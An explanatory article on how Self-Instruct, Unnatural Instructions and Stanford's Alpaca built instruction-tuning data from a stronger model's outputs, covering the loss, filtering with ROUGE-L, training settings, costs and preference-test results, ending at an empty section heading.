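# Alpaca and WizardLM: Building Instruction-Tuning Data from a Stronger Model's Outputs

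## Instruction tuning and the shortage of training examples

Alpaca and WizardLM are language models that two research teams built in early 2023 by training a small open model on text from a larger commercial one. The Alpaca team, at Stanford University, had an OpenAI model write 52,000 instructions and answers to them. The WizardLM team then had ChatGPT rewrite those instructions into harder ones over several rounds. Researchers call this way of training *distillation*, with the commercial model as the *teacher* and the small model as the *student*.

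The Alpaca and WizardLM teams both faced a shortage of training examples. After pretraining, a language model does not reliably do what a user asks. Training it to do so requires examples of instructions paired with good responses, and in 2022 a few companies kept the most useful examples in-house.

### Why a base model does not answer

A language model gives every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) a probability, given the text so far. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating. Its main training uses web pages, books and code. This training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. A model with only this training is a *base model*. The best-known base model in 2022 was GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020).

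To a base model, an instruction is the opening of a document. On the web, an answer may come next, but so may another instruction, as on a page of writing assignments, or a list of options, as in an exam. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of each. Asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more story assignments. Asked what a certain list does in a short program, it produced four multiple-choice options without choosing one. The team selected these prompts to illustrate the behavior but did not select the outputs, and GPT-3 answers the programming question about half the time.

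Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave another example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). When asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might respond with theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it predicts text that fits the pattern of some random web page. Fortune (2022) described the model responding to nearly the same prompt with more phrases like the prompt itself. Both are plausible continuations, and the model may produce either.

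Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *SELF-INSTRUCT*, tested GPT-3 on 119 language tasks with 100 cases each. They compared its output with reference answers using ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-3 scored 6.8 before training on instructions and 39.9 after. The untuned model mostly wrote irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop at the right point.

A score that low is poor evidence that a model lacks ability. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared a later base model, Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, with Meta's chat-tuned version. On 18 conventional language tasks, the two averaged 49.3 and 49.2. On AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended responses, the base model scored almost zero and the chat model scored 79. The base model therefore had roughly the same abilities but did not use them when a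 user simply made a request.

Users of base models got around this by putting a few worked examples, or some other suitable opening, before the request. Two members of the Ouyang team each spent an hour searching for the best opening for GPT-3. With that opening, human judges still preferred InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3, 71% of the time. They preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time when GPT-3 had no opening.

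### Instruction tuning and its loss

*Instruction tuning* means further training of a base model on pairs of an instruction and a good response. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, used the term for their work at Google on a model called FLAN. One of their illustrations makes a convenient training pair:

- Instruction *I*: Please translate this sentence to French: "The dog runs."
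- Response *R*: Le chien court.

The mechanism is still next-token prediction. What changes is the text, and the part of it that counts. If the response consists of tokens $r_1, \ldots, r_n$, the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log P(r_j \mid I, r_1, \ldots, r_{j-1})$$

The model gives each token of the response a probability, based on the instruction and the response so far, and the loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. A token with probability near 1 adds almost nothing to the loss, and an unlikely token adds a lot.

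Suppose, with invented figures and one token per word, that a base model gives "Le" a probability of only 0.02 because another English sentence seems a more likely continuation. After "Le", it gives "chien" 0.8 and then "court" 0.9. The loss is about 4.24, of which the first word contributes 3.91. If training raises "Le" to 0.9 and changes nothing else, the loss falls to 0.43. In this example, training has changed only how likely the model is to begin a translation, not its knowledge of French. Real responses also end with a special marker, so the model learns where to stop.

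The usual loss counts only the response's tokens and treats the instruction as context. This is more a convention than a proven optimum. Shi and colleagues counted the instruction's tokens too, and found that this helped most when instructions were long and responses short, or when there were few examples. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) trained 525 models, varying how much instruction and response tokens counted toward the loss. The usual setting, zero for the instruction and one for the response, never gave the best average over five benchmarks, and the best setting beat it by 6.55% on average. That figure probably overstates the benefit, since the best of 35 settings was chosen using the same benchmarks. The gain also ranged from under 1% to 20%, depending on the model and dataset. Wang and colleagues used the usual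 loss.

Early results gave little reason to try instruction tuning on a model as small as Alpaca's base model, which has 7 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning improved models of about 70 billion parameters or more on kinds of task absent from the training data, but made models of 8 billion or fewer worse. They suspected that the training tasks used up the small models' capacity.

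### Why examples were scarce in 2022

OpenAI got the training examples that others wanted by hiring about 40 contractors for InstructGPT to write good responses to prompts. Some prompts came from customers, and the contractors wrote others. OpenAI tuned GPT-3 on the resulting set of about 13,000 prompts with responses. The contractors then ranked alternative outputs, and OpenAI trained the model further to produce what they ranked highly, a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger.

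None of this data was public. On the checklist for their conference paper, Ouyang and colleagues answered "No" when asked whether they had included the code, data and instructions needed to reproduce their main results.

Most of the publicly available examples came from academic research on language processing. Wei and colleagues judged that writing many new tasks from scratch would take too many resources, so they wrote ten instruction templates by hand for each of 62 existing datasets. For example, a dataset of film reviews labelled positive or negative became a set of questions about each review's sentiment. The T0 project also recast existing datasets as instructions.

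These collections lean towards tasks that a computer can grade, such as classification and question answering. Ouyang and colleagues found that such tasks made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. They also tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of the two public collections, and on customers' prompts both versions did slightly worse than GPT-3 tuned on the roughly 13,000 human-written demonstrations. In direct comparisons, contractors preferred the full InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. These tests favoured the models trained on OpenAI's own data, because the test prompts came from the same source as their training prompts.

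Writing suitable training examples by hand is slow. Wang and colleagues point out that it takes creativity to think of new tasks and expertise to solve them, and that people asked to invent tasks tend to fall back on familiar ones. Academics also had no easily accessible model to study that came close to the commercial ones, which Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues gave as their motive for *Alpaca*.

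### The models available as teachers and students

By the end of 2022, the commercial models could supply the missing text. On 28 November, in the same week as ChatGPT, OpenAI released text-davinci-003, a GPT-3 model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Scale, which supplied some of that feedback, reported in *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* that the model's outputs were about 65% longer than its predecessor's on the same prompts. ChatGPT was a conversational model related to InstructGPT. OpenAI (2022) tuned it from a GPT-3.5 series model, using dialogues in which human trainers played both the user and the assistant, and then ranked outputs as before.

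In February 2023, Meta released LLaMA, a family of base models with 7 to 65 billion parameters that were suitable for training on a stronger model's outputs. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, trained them only on publicly available data, using a trillion tokens for the 7B model. The 13B model beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks at less than a tenth of its size, and could run on a single graphics processor. Researchers could get the parameters and train them further, although Meta limited the licence to noncommercial use and granted access case by case (Meta AI, *Introducing LLaMA*, 2023).

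Training LLaMA on text-davinci-003's output counts as distillation only in a loose sense. In the classical version the student learns to match the teacher's whole probability distribution at every step, and the loss is

$$-\sum_{j}\sum_{v} P_{\text{teacher}}(v \mid I, r_1, \ldots, r_{j-1}) \, \log P_{\text{student}}(v \mid I, r_1, \ldots, r_{j-1})$$

where *v* runs over every token in the vocabulary. If the teacher gives "court" a probability of 0.8 and "galope" 0.1, the student learns both figures from one example. This requires access to the teacher's probabilities and, in the simple form, a vocabulary that the two models share.

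OpenAI sold its models through an API, an interface that lets a customer's program send text and get text back, at most with probabilities for a few of the most likely tokens. So the student is trained on "court", without the information that "galope" came second. The inner sum reduces to the term for the one token that the teacher wrote, which leaves the ordinary instruction-tuning loss. The two losses would agree on average over a very large number of responses sampled from the teacher, but Alpaca's data contain only one response per instruction. Training on text is simpler, because any model that writes text can teach any model that reads it. From here on, distillation means training on text unless stated otherwise.

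### How researchers test the students

Work on these models often uses two kinds of test. In a preference test, a person or another language model compares or grades responses. In a scored benchmark, a program checks each answer against a reference or, if it is code, runs it.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | What the score means |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | Respond to 805 open-ended prompts | Win rate: how often a judge model prefers the response to a fixed opponent's |
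| MT-Bench | Respond to 80 questions, each with a follow-up | Average grade from 1 to 10 by a judge model |
| GSM8K | Solve school-level mathematics word problems | Share of correct final answers |
| HumanEval | Write a Python function from a description | Share of programs that pass the tests |
| Natural Questions | Answer factual questions from memory | Share of answers that match a reference |

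Before any tuning, LLaMA 7B solved 11.0% of GSM8K and 10.5% of HumanEval on a single attempt. It correctly answered 16.8% of Natural Questions without examples in the prompt. These figures are the baselines for judging whether a 7B student has gained in mathematics, code or knowledge.

A win rate is hard to interpret without knowing which model the responses were compared with and who judged them. The first version of AlpacaEval compares responses with text-davinci-003's and uses GPT-4 as judge, while version 2.0 compares them with GPT-4's and uses GPT-4 Turbo as judge. Shi and colleagues report that the 7B Llama 2 chat model had a win rate of 79% on the first version and 6.5% on the second. Human judges can also disagree, and Ouyang's trained contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons.

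Judges also tend to prefer long answers and tidy formatting, such as lists. OpenAI attributed ChatGPT's wordiness partly to trainers who preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. Model judges have the same bias, and AlpacaEval's maintainers later added a win rate that corrects for length. The bias matters for distillation because a student can quickly pick up its teacher's length and layout, and its win rate may rise even if its answers are not correct more often. Scored benchmarks largely avoid this bias, but they test only questions with checkable answers, which leaves out most of what OpenAI's customers wanted.

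### From December 2022 to April 2023

In December 2022, a few weeks after text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT came out, Wang and colleagues published Self-Instruct, a method for having a model write its own training examples from a small human-written set. Meta released LLaMA on 24 February 2023, and on 13 March the Stanford team announced Alpaca, a LLaMA 7B model trained on examples that text-davinci-003 had generated using a version of Self-Instruct. In April the WizardLM team published a method for making instructions harder, starting with Alpaca's.

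## How Self-Instruct grows 175 tasks into 52,000

GPT-3 may respond to a request for a story by writing three more story assignments. This doesn't help the user, but it does produce new instructions, and Wang and colleagues built Self-Instruct on this tendency. Their program shows GPT-3 a short list of tasks and collects the new tasks it adds. GPT-3 then writes inputs and answers for them. The program filters the results and adds the remaining instructions to the pool from which it draws the next list. Finally, the team trained GPT-3 on the text it had written. The same model was therefore both teacher and student, unlike in the later projects that borrowed the method.

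### Growing the pool of instructions

A task in Self-Instruct consists of an instruction and one or more *instances*, each an input paired with an output. For "Sort the given list ascendingly", the input is a list and the output is the same list in ascending order. Self-Instruct also allows tasks with no input, such as "Write an essay about school safety". The same task can also be written as a general instruction to write an essay on a given topic, with "school safety" as the input.

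The pool starts with 175 seed tasks, each with one instance. The team and their labmates wrote these tasks without looking at existing datasets or the test tasks, according to the first author's dissertation, *Scalable Data Paradigms for Steering General-Purpose Language Models* (Wang, 2025).

For each prompt, the program draws eight instructions at random, six from the human-written tasks and two from those that GPT-3 wrote earlier. The prompt opens with "Come up with a series of tasks:", lists the eight instructions as Task 1 to Task 8, and ends with "Task 9:". GPT-3 continues the list, and the program cuts it off at "Task 16" at the latest, so one prompt yields at most seven new instructions.

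Wang and colleagues included the two generated instructions to increase diversity. The six seed tasks limit the damage from bad generated tasks, which never make up more than a quarter of a prompt. The 175 seed tasks also allow for many different prompts, since there are about 37 billion ways to choose six of them. CAMEL-AI's public data-generation toolkit uses the same six-to-two ratio by default (*Source code for camel.datagen.self_instruct.self_instruct*).

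### Writing inputs and answers

The program next has GPT-3 decide whether each new instruction describes a classification task, meaning one with a small set of possible answers, such as detecting hate speech in a Reddit thread. A task like explaining how to do a physical exercise doesn't count. The prompt for this step includes 12 classification tasks and 19 other tasks from the seed set as examples.

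For non-classification tasks, the program uses the *input-first* order. The prompt contains several complete tasks followed by the new instruction. GPT-3 writes an input, if the task needs one, then the output.

For classification tasks, this order produced lopsided data. Given a task about detecting grammatical errors, GPT-3 usually wrote grammatical sentences as inputs, so most instances had the same answer. A student trained on them could learn to give that answer regardless of the sentence. For these tasks the program uses the *output-first* order, in which GPT-3 writes a possible label, then an input to match it, and repeats this for the other labels. For a task about spotting promotional emails, it would write "Promotion" and an advertisement, then "Not Promotion" and an ordinary message.

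With an instruction *I*, an input *x* and a label *y*, the two orders are:

- **Input-first:** draw *x* from $P(x \mid I)$, then *y* from $P(y \mid I, x)$.
- **Output-first:** go through the labels *y* in turn, and for each one draw *x* from $P(x \mid I, y)$.

When the model writes inputs first, the mix of labels depends on which inputs it tends to write, even if it labels them accurately. If it lists the labels first, it then writes an input for each one, but the input may not fit the label, and no later step checks that it does. Wang and colleagues still listed producing balanced labels among the method's difficulties.

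### What the filters catch

Several filters are simple rules, none of which checks whether an answer is correct. The program drops instructions that are too long or too short, and it drops those that contain words such as "image" or "graph" because GPT-3 handles only text. It also drops duplicate instances, instances that have the same input but different outputs, and outputs that only repeat the input.

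The main diversity filter adds a new instruction to the pool only if its ROUGE-L score against every instruction already there is below 0.7. Lin introduced this measure in *ROUGE* to grade machine-written summaries against human-written ones. It uses the *longest common subsequence* of two texts, the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed.

If text *X* has *m* words, text *Y* has *n* words, and their longest common subsequence has length $\mathrm{LCS}(X, Y)$, then

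$$R = \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(X, Y)}{m}, \qquad P = \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(X, Y)}{n}, \qquad \text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2PR}{P + R} = \frac{2\,\mathrm{LCS}(X, Y)}{m + n}$$

This version gives equal weight to *R*, the share of *X* that *Y* matches, and *P*, the share of *Y* that *X* matches. The score runs from 0 to 1, or from 0 to 100 when researchers report it as a benchmark result.

Suppose the pool already contains "Write a poem about the sea", which has six words:

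| New instruction | Words in common, in order | ROUGE-L | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a story about the sea | 5 (write, a, about, the, sea) | 10/12 = 0.83 | Out |
| About the sea, write a poem | 3 (write, a, poem) | 6/12 = 0.50 | In |
| Compose verses on the ocean | 1 (the) | 2/11 = 0.18 | In |

The filter rejects the story, which is a different task, and accepts two instructions that ask for nearly the same thing as the one in the pool. The second instruction has the same six words as the original, but it passes because the measure counts only one common sequence, either "write a poem" or "about the sea". Lin pointed out this weakness with "the gunman police killed", which scores 0.5 against "police killed the gunman". "The gunman kill police", which reverses the meaning, gets the same score.

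Longer instructions need more changes to pass, but not many. The average generated instruction has about 16 words, and two instructions of that length can share 11 words in order and still score below 0.7.

ROUGE-L therefore limits repeated wording, but it limits repeated tasks only when their wording is also similar. Paraphrases that get through may still be useful. *Unnatural Instructions* (Honovich, Scialom and colleagues, 2022), a similar project from the same month, used a model to reword each instruction, which expanded its data from about 68,000 examples to 240,670. Adding the reworded instructions raised the student model's score from 42.0 to 50.7 on LMentry, a test of basic language abilities, but lowered it from 51.9 to 49.3 on the benchmark whose format the original data imitated. Part of the LMentry gain remained when the number of examples was held constant. Reworded instructions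 seem to help a student model handle unfamiliar phrasing, even though they add no new tasks.

### The finished dataset

The process produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 instances. About 22% of the instructions were classification tasks, and about 44% of the instances had no input. Instructions averaged 16 words and outputs averaged 19. Generating the data cost about $600, or less than a cent per instance. Honovich and colleagues cite an estimate of $0.50 to $1 for a human-written example.

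To measure variety, Wang and colleagues looked for the main verb of each instruction and its object, as in "write" and "story". About half the instructions had this structure. The 20 most common verbs, each with its four most common objects, covered only 14% of the whole set. More than half of the instructions scored below 0.3 in ROUGE-L against their most similar seed task. The ROUGE-L result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the filter used the same measure, which compares wording. "Compose verses on the ocean" would count as very different from a seed task about a sea poem.

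One member of the team checked the quality of 200 randomly chosen instructions, with one instance each. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, and the input suited the instruction in 79%. The output was correct and acceptable in 58%, and all three parts were valid in 54%. With a sample of 200, the last figure has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way.

Some of the errors came from treating ordinary questions as programming exercises. GPT-3 answered "What is your salary?" with a few lines of code that return a salary. It also responded to "The house on fire! go!" by advising the user to fetch a pan of water from the kitchen. An example in the team's own prompts contains a mistake too. It asks for all the country names in a paragraph, but the answer includes "English" and "German", which are not countries.

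Wang and colleagues kept the faulty data in the training set. Most flawed instances were at least in the right format or partly correct, and the researchers argued that these could still show a model how to follow instructions. Later projects filtered such data more strictly.

Filters also cannot add the kinds of tasks that GPT-3 seldom writes. Wang and colleagues expected the method to help most with tasks that are common in GPT-3's pretraining text, and to be brittle on unusual ones. They also warned that the loop might amplify social biases, since the model learns from its own text and some of that text goes back into its prompts. They did not measure either effect. They were also concerned that the method might work best with very large models, which few researchers could afford to use.

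### What GPT-3 gained from its own text

Tuning GPT-3 on this data cost $338. The team then compared the resulting model with GPT-3 tuned on two academic collections, T0's and Super-NaturalInstructions, and with OpenAI's own instruction-tuned models. One test was the benchmark of 119 language tasks, and the other was a set of 252 new tasks that team members wrote to resemble users' requests, such as drafting an email or outlining a blog post. The task writers graded the responses to the new tasks as A (valid and satisfying), B (acceptable, with minor flaws), C (relevant, with significant errors) or D (irrelevant or invalid). Wang's dissertation gives the counts behind the percentages below.

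| Model | Benchmark, ROUGE-L | User tasks, graded A | User tasks, graded A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, untuned | 6.8 | 0% | under 1% |
| GPT-3 with T0 data | 37.9 | 17% | 30% |
| GPT-3 with Super-NaturalInstructions | 49.5 | 29% | 41% |
| GPT-3 with Self-Instruct | 39.9 | 44% | 64% |
| GPT-3 with both of the last two | 51.6 | 33% | 54% |
| InstructGPT (text-davinci-001) | 40.8 | 51% | 69% |
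| text-davinci-003 | not tested | 76% | 88% |

Much of GPT-3's improvement on the benchmark may come from learning when to stop, which the untuned model often failed to do. If the reference answer is one word and a model writes that word followed by 50 others, its ROUGE-L score is 2/52, or about 4 out of 100.

On the same benchmark, Self-Instruct came within a point of text-davinci-001, a version of InstructGPT that OpenAI had tuned on human demonstrations. On the user tasks, counting grades A and B together, it was 5 percentage points behind. That gap is 12 tasks out of 252, small enough for chance to explain. The newer text-davinci-003 was far ahead of both models on the user tasks. Wang and colleagues left it out of the benchmark comparison because OpenAI had probably trained it on data that included the test tasks.

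Training on academic data from Super-NaturalInstructions gave much higher benchmark scores than training on Self-Instruct data, but fewer good responses on the user tasks. The benchmark's tasks also came from Super-NaturalInstructions, though they were not the ones used for training. Adding the academic data to the Self-Instruct data raised the benchmark score from 39.9 to 51.6 but cut the share of A grades on the user tasks from 44% to 33%. The generated tasks were closer to what users ask for, and this seems to have mattered more than their many errors.

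Wang and colleagues also varied the amount of data. GPT-3 trained on the 175 human-written seed tasks alone earned an A on 31.0% of the user tasks, more than two thirds of the 44.4% it reached with the full set. That percentage showed almost no improvement after about 16,000 instructions, and performance on the benchmark levelled off after a few hundred.

This fits the team's explanation of why the method works. They contrasted two extreme hypotheses, one that human feedback teaches a model things it did not learn in pretraining, and the other that the model is already familiar with instructions and needs only a light adjustment. They thought the truth was closer to the second, particularly for large models. The gain from 175 examples supports this view, since so few examples can hardly have taught GPT-3 much about emails or blog posts.

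These results date from when GPT-3 was among the best base models available. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023), which has the same first author as the Self-Instruct paper, tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA separately on each of a dozen instruction datasets. With the Self-Instruct data, the model did worse than untuned LLaMA on all five benchmarks for which the study gives both scores. It fell from 42.3 to 30.4 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and from 28.6 to 12.5 on the HumanEval programming test with ten attempts per problem. Its average over all the tests was 21.8, compared with 26.9 for Unnatural Instructions and 29.0 for Alpaca's data. LLaMA 13B was already a stronger base model than GPT-3, so GPT-3's short and often wrong answers were poor examples for it to imitate.

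### Better answers to the same instructions

In Unnatural Instructions, Honovich and colleagues started from only 15 examples, compared with Self-Instruct's 175 tasks, and arranged them in five fixed prompts of three. They generated the data with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had already tuned to follow instructions. With so few prompts, they relied on random sampling to vary the instructions and inputs. For the answers, they chose the most probable token at every step to favour accuracy. In their review of 200 examples, 56.5% were correct throughout, close to Self-Instruct's 54%, although different people did the grading.

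They then replaced text-davinci-002 with untuned GPT-3, one stage at a time. For each version, they trained the same 11-billion-parameter student model on 2,000 examples and measured its ROUGE-L score on held-out tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions.

| Writer of the instructions and inputs | Writer of the answers | Student's score |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-002 | 48.7 |
| GPT-3 | text-davinci-002 | 44.2 |
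| GPT-3 | GPT-3 | 4.1 |

A base model was thus a reasonable source of instructions but a very bad source of answers. GPT-3 often began with the right answer and then repeated itself or changed topic, and the student model was trained on the whole text. The 4.1 figure makes the problem look worse than it was for Self-Instruct, which got usable answers from the same kind of model. Self-Instruct's prompts showed GPT-3 several complete tasks, and its program cut the text off where the next task began, whereas Honovich and colleagues gave the model only the task and the word "Output:".

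To test the effect of better answers, Wang and colleagues kept the instructions and inputs that GPT-3 had written, had text-davinci-003 write new outputs for all of them, and tuned GPT-3 on the result. The share of user tasks graded A rose from 44.4% to 54.4%. This 10-point gain was almost as large as the 13 points gained by going from 175 seed tasks to the full generated set, even though the unsuitable instructions and inputs were still in the data.

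The grades do not separate accuracy from style, so the improvement may come partly from fuller or better organized answers. Because GPT-3 was now learning from a stronger model, this experiment is a case of distillation. Alpaca's team had text-davinci-003 write both the instructions and the answers.

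## How Alpaca changed the recipe and what it produced

In Self-Instruct, GPT-3 was both teacher and student. Alpaca's team instead used text-davinci-003 as the teacher and LLaMA 7B, a much smaller model from another company, as the student. LLaMA could therefore train on better answers than it would have written itself.

Those answers benefited from human feedback that OpenAI had already paid for. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *AlpacaFarm* that text-davinci-003 was the only model in OpenAI's instruct series trained with reinforcement learning. Alpaca had no human-feedback training, according to the Stanford Hashimoto Group's *Alpaca Model Card*, but it benefited indirectly by imitating a model that usually answered the request and then stopped.

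### Five changes to the pipeline

The project's README, which the software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces, lists five changes to Self-Instruct: the new teacher, a prompt with explicit requirements, 20 instructions per request, no separate treatment of classification tasks, and one instance per instruction.

Alpaca could use a new kind of prompt because its teacher, text-davinci-003, could follow written rules. Self-Instruct's prompt was little more than a list for GPT-3 to continue. Alpaca's prompt contains a request for 20 diverse task instructions and rules for writing them. The model should avoid repeating verbs, mix questions with commands, and include different types of task, such as open-ended writing, classification and editing. Inputs should contain realistic data, and answers should stay under 100 words.

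After the rules, the prompt lists three seed tasks with their inputs and answers. In the generation code on the research group's GitHub account, tatsu-lab, the model continues the list from task 4 and stops when it reaches task 20. One request therefore yields at most 16 new records, slightly fewer than the README suggests. If the model reaches its output limit first, the program discards the unfinished last task.

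Most of the saving comes from writing whole tasks in batches, because Alpaca's team paid for the rules and three examples only once per batch. Self-Instruct needed two further requests for every new instruction, and each request meant paying again for a long prompt full of examples.

In exchange, the team gave up separate control over the answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. Wang and colleagues used 0.7 for instructions and 0 for inputs and answers; at 0, the model always picks the most probable token. Alpaca's program generates instructions, inputs and answers in one pass at a temperature of 1. This randomness makes the tasks more varied but can also make the answers less accurate.

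Dropping the classification branch saved one request per instruction, but it also removed Self-Instruct's method of balancing labels, which was to generate the output before the input. With only one instance per instruction, no single task could have had balanced labels anyway, but labels across the whole dataset may still be skewed towards those that text-davinci-003 tends to write inputs for.

With only one instance per instruction, the student is also never trained on the same instruction with different inputs. This probably did little harm. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work and their own early experiments in which using fewer instances per task did not make models worse at unfamiliar tasks.

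The code also makes a change that the README doesn't list. Self-Instruct put two generated instructions into each prompt, but Alpaca's program takes its examples only from the 175 seed tasks. This removes the feedback loop that worried Wang and colleagues, because a bad generated task cannot lead to more like it. But the examples never move beyond the seed tasks. Each prompt uses three of them, which allows about 878,000 combinations, but the full dataset took at least 3,251 requests, so the average seed task appeared in more than 50 prompts.

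### What the program filters

The program's filters resemble Self-Instruct's and apply only to the instruction. They drop instructions with three words or fewer, or more than 150, and any that contain words such as "image", "music" or "draw", which excludes harmless requests like "Draw a conclusion from this paragraph". They also drop instructions that begin with "Write a program", because the model tended to add those words to existing tasks, which made it unclear whether the answer should be code or a result. The program also keeps Self-Instruct's ROUGE-L limit of 0.7.

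The code doesn't check whether answers are correct, and one line can cut them short. It stops the model wherever the characters "20." appear, not only at the start of task 20, so an answer that ended with "in 2020." would enter the dataset as "in 20".

| | Self-Instruct | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | GPT-3 | text-davinci-003 |
| Student | GPT-3 | LLaMA 7B |
| Examples in the prompt for new instructions | 6 seed and 2 generated instructions | 3 complete seed tasks |
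| New instructions per request | Up to 7 | Up to 16, with inputs and answers |
| Instructions in the dataset | 52,445 | 52,002 |
| Instances in the dataset | 82,439 | 52,002 |
| Instances with an input | 56% | About 40% |
| Cost of generating the data | About $600 | Under $500 |

### The finished records

Each record has an instruction, an optional input and an output. One of them reads:

- Instruction: Identify the odd one out.
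- Input: Twitter, Instagram, Telegram
- Output: Telegram

Answers in the Alpaca data range from a few words to a paragraph. *Generating the prompts for experiments*, an Alan Turing Institute tutorial that uses the data, quotes one record with the input "Light" and the answer "Bright and Dim." and another whose answer explains engineering design in several sentences.

The project's datasheet, tatsu-lab's *Alpaca Instruction Following Dataset*, warns that some instructions may have no good answer. It gives no error rate, and the team did not publish a check like Self-Instruct's, in which an author graded 200 examples. Other groups later cleaned and filtered the data.

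The README describes the data as much more diverse than Self-Instruct's, based on a preliminary study of the main verbs in the instructions and their objects. This is weak evidence of greater diversity, because the prompt given to text-davinci-003 included a rule against repeating verbs, which a model can follow by rewording similar tasks. The rule also works only within one request, since the prompt doesn't include the lists generated in other requests.

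### Training LLaMA 7B

Before training, the program puts each record into a fixed template. The template opens with a sentence explaining that an instruction follows, then gives the instruction, any input and the response under separate headings. Wang and colleagues had varied the layout so that their model could handle different formats, but Alpaca uses only two layouts, one with an input and one without. The public demo used only the layout without an input, so when a user pasted in an article to summarize, the model received it in a different layout from the one used for such tasks in training.

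Alpaca uses the usual loss, computed only on the answer, as the code quoted in *Simple solution to training causal LMs with seq2seq objective* (2023) shows.

The team trained the 7B model for three epochs, or passes through the data, in batches of 128 records. It limited each record to 512 tokens and set the learning rate, which controls the size of each update to the parameters, at $2 \times 10^{-5}$. The model makes one update per batch, so the number of updates is about

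$$3 \times \frac{52{,}002}{128} \approx 1{,}220$$

The learning rate rises over the first 3% of these steps and then gradually falls.

The README estimates that training a 7B model takes 112 GB of memory. Each of the 7 billion parameters takes 4 bytes, and training also stores a gradient and two running averages for each parameter, which quadruples the total. Each A100 graphics processor had 80 GB, so the code divides these values among several processors. The first run took three hours on eight A100s.

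The team did not test whether 128 was the best batch size. It also trained only one model of each size, 7B and 13B, so it could not tell how much the results would vary between runs.

### What the $600 covered

Generating the data cost less than $500, or just under one cent per record, and training cost less than $100. The README describes the data as costing much less than Self-Instruct's, but it cost only slightly less per instruction and more per instance. Self-Instruct cost about 1.1 cents per instruction and 0.7 cents per instance, because many of its instructions had more than one instance. Alpaca cost just under one cent by either measure, although its answers came from a better model.

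The total leaves out salaries, the seed tasks and, most importantly, the work that Meta and OpenAI had put into their models. Alpaca was trained on at most 80 million tokens, counting repeats, while Meta had trained LLaMA 7B on a trillion. In The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023), Tatsunori Hashimoto, one of the three faculty members on the project, credited much of Alpaca's performance to LLaMA and said that the base model was still a key bottleneck.

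### Ninety wins against 89

The five student authors evaluated Alpaca by comparing its answers with text-davinci-003's on user tasks written by the Self-Instruct team, such as drafting emails. They did not know which model had written which answer. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. Taori and colleagues were surprised that such a small model did so well with so little data, and they acknowledged that the test was limited in scale and diversity.

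Alpaca's win rate was 90/179, or 50.3%. The 95% margin of error is

$$1.96 \sqrt{\frac{0.503 \times 0.497}{179}} \approx 0.073$$

or about 7 percentage points either way. The result is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from 43% to 58%. If the true rate had been 45%, a test of this size would have shown a significant difference from 50% only about one time in four. The result is therefore poor evidence that the two models were equally good, even on these tasks.

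Even with a larger sample, the test would have covered only single requests, not conversations, and measured preference rather than correctness. Its tasks were also somewhat close to the seed tasks behind Alpaca's data. When Wang and colleagues matched each seed instruction with the most similar test instruction, the ROUGE-L score averaged 0.34 for the user tasks, compared with 0.21 for their academic benchmark.

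Dubois and colleagues, who included all five student authors, later ran a larger test with 805 instructions, including the 252 user tasks. Crowdworkers preferred Alpaca's answer to text-davinci-003's 40.7% of the time. The documentation reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *alpaca_eval* gives a lower figure, 26.5%, with GPT-4 as judge.

| Judges | Comparisons | Alpaca's win rate against text-davinci-003 | 95% range |
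|---|---|---|---|
| Five student authors | 179 | 50.3% | 43–58% |
| Crowdworkers | 805 | 40.7% | 37–44% |
| GPT-4, on AlpacaEval | 805 | 26.5% | 24–29% |

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the first two results, but the judges and the mix of instructions both changed between them. Length probably accounts for some of the drop to 26.5%. The text-davinci-003 answers in AlpacaEval are longer than the ones the crowdworkers saw, and when two answers differed noticeably in length, GPT-4 preferred the longer one 68% of the time and the human judges 64%.

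Even the less favorable tests show a large gain from training. Crowdworkers preferred untuned LLaMA 7B to text-davinci-003 only 6.5% of the time. About a fifth of the data was enough for most of the gain. Dubois and colleagues trained another LLaMA 7B on 10,000 of the records, and crowdworkers preferred it to text-davinci-003 44.3% of the time, slightly more often than they preferred Alpaca, which was trained on all 52,000. Their simulated judges, a set of prompted language models, rated Alpaca slightly higher, so the two models were probably about equally good. At Alpaca's prices, 10,000 records would have cost less than $100.

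### Short answers and false ones

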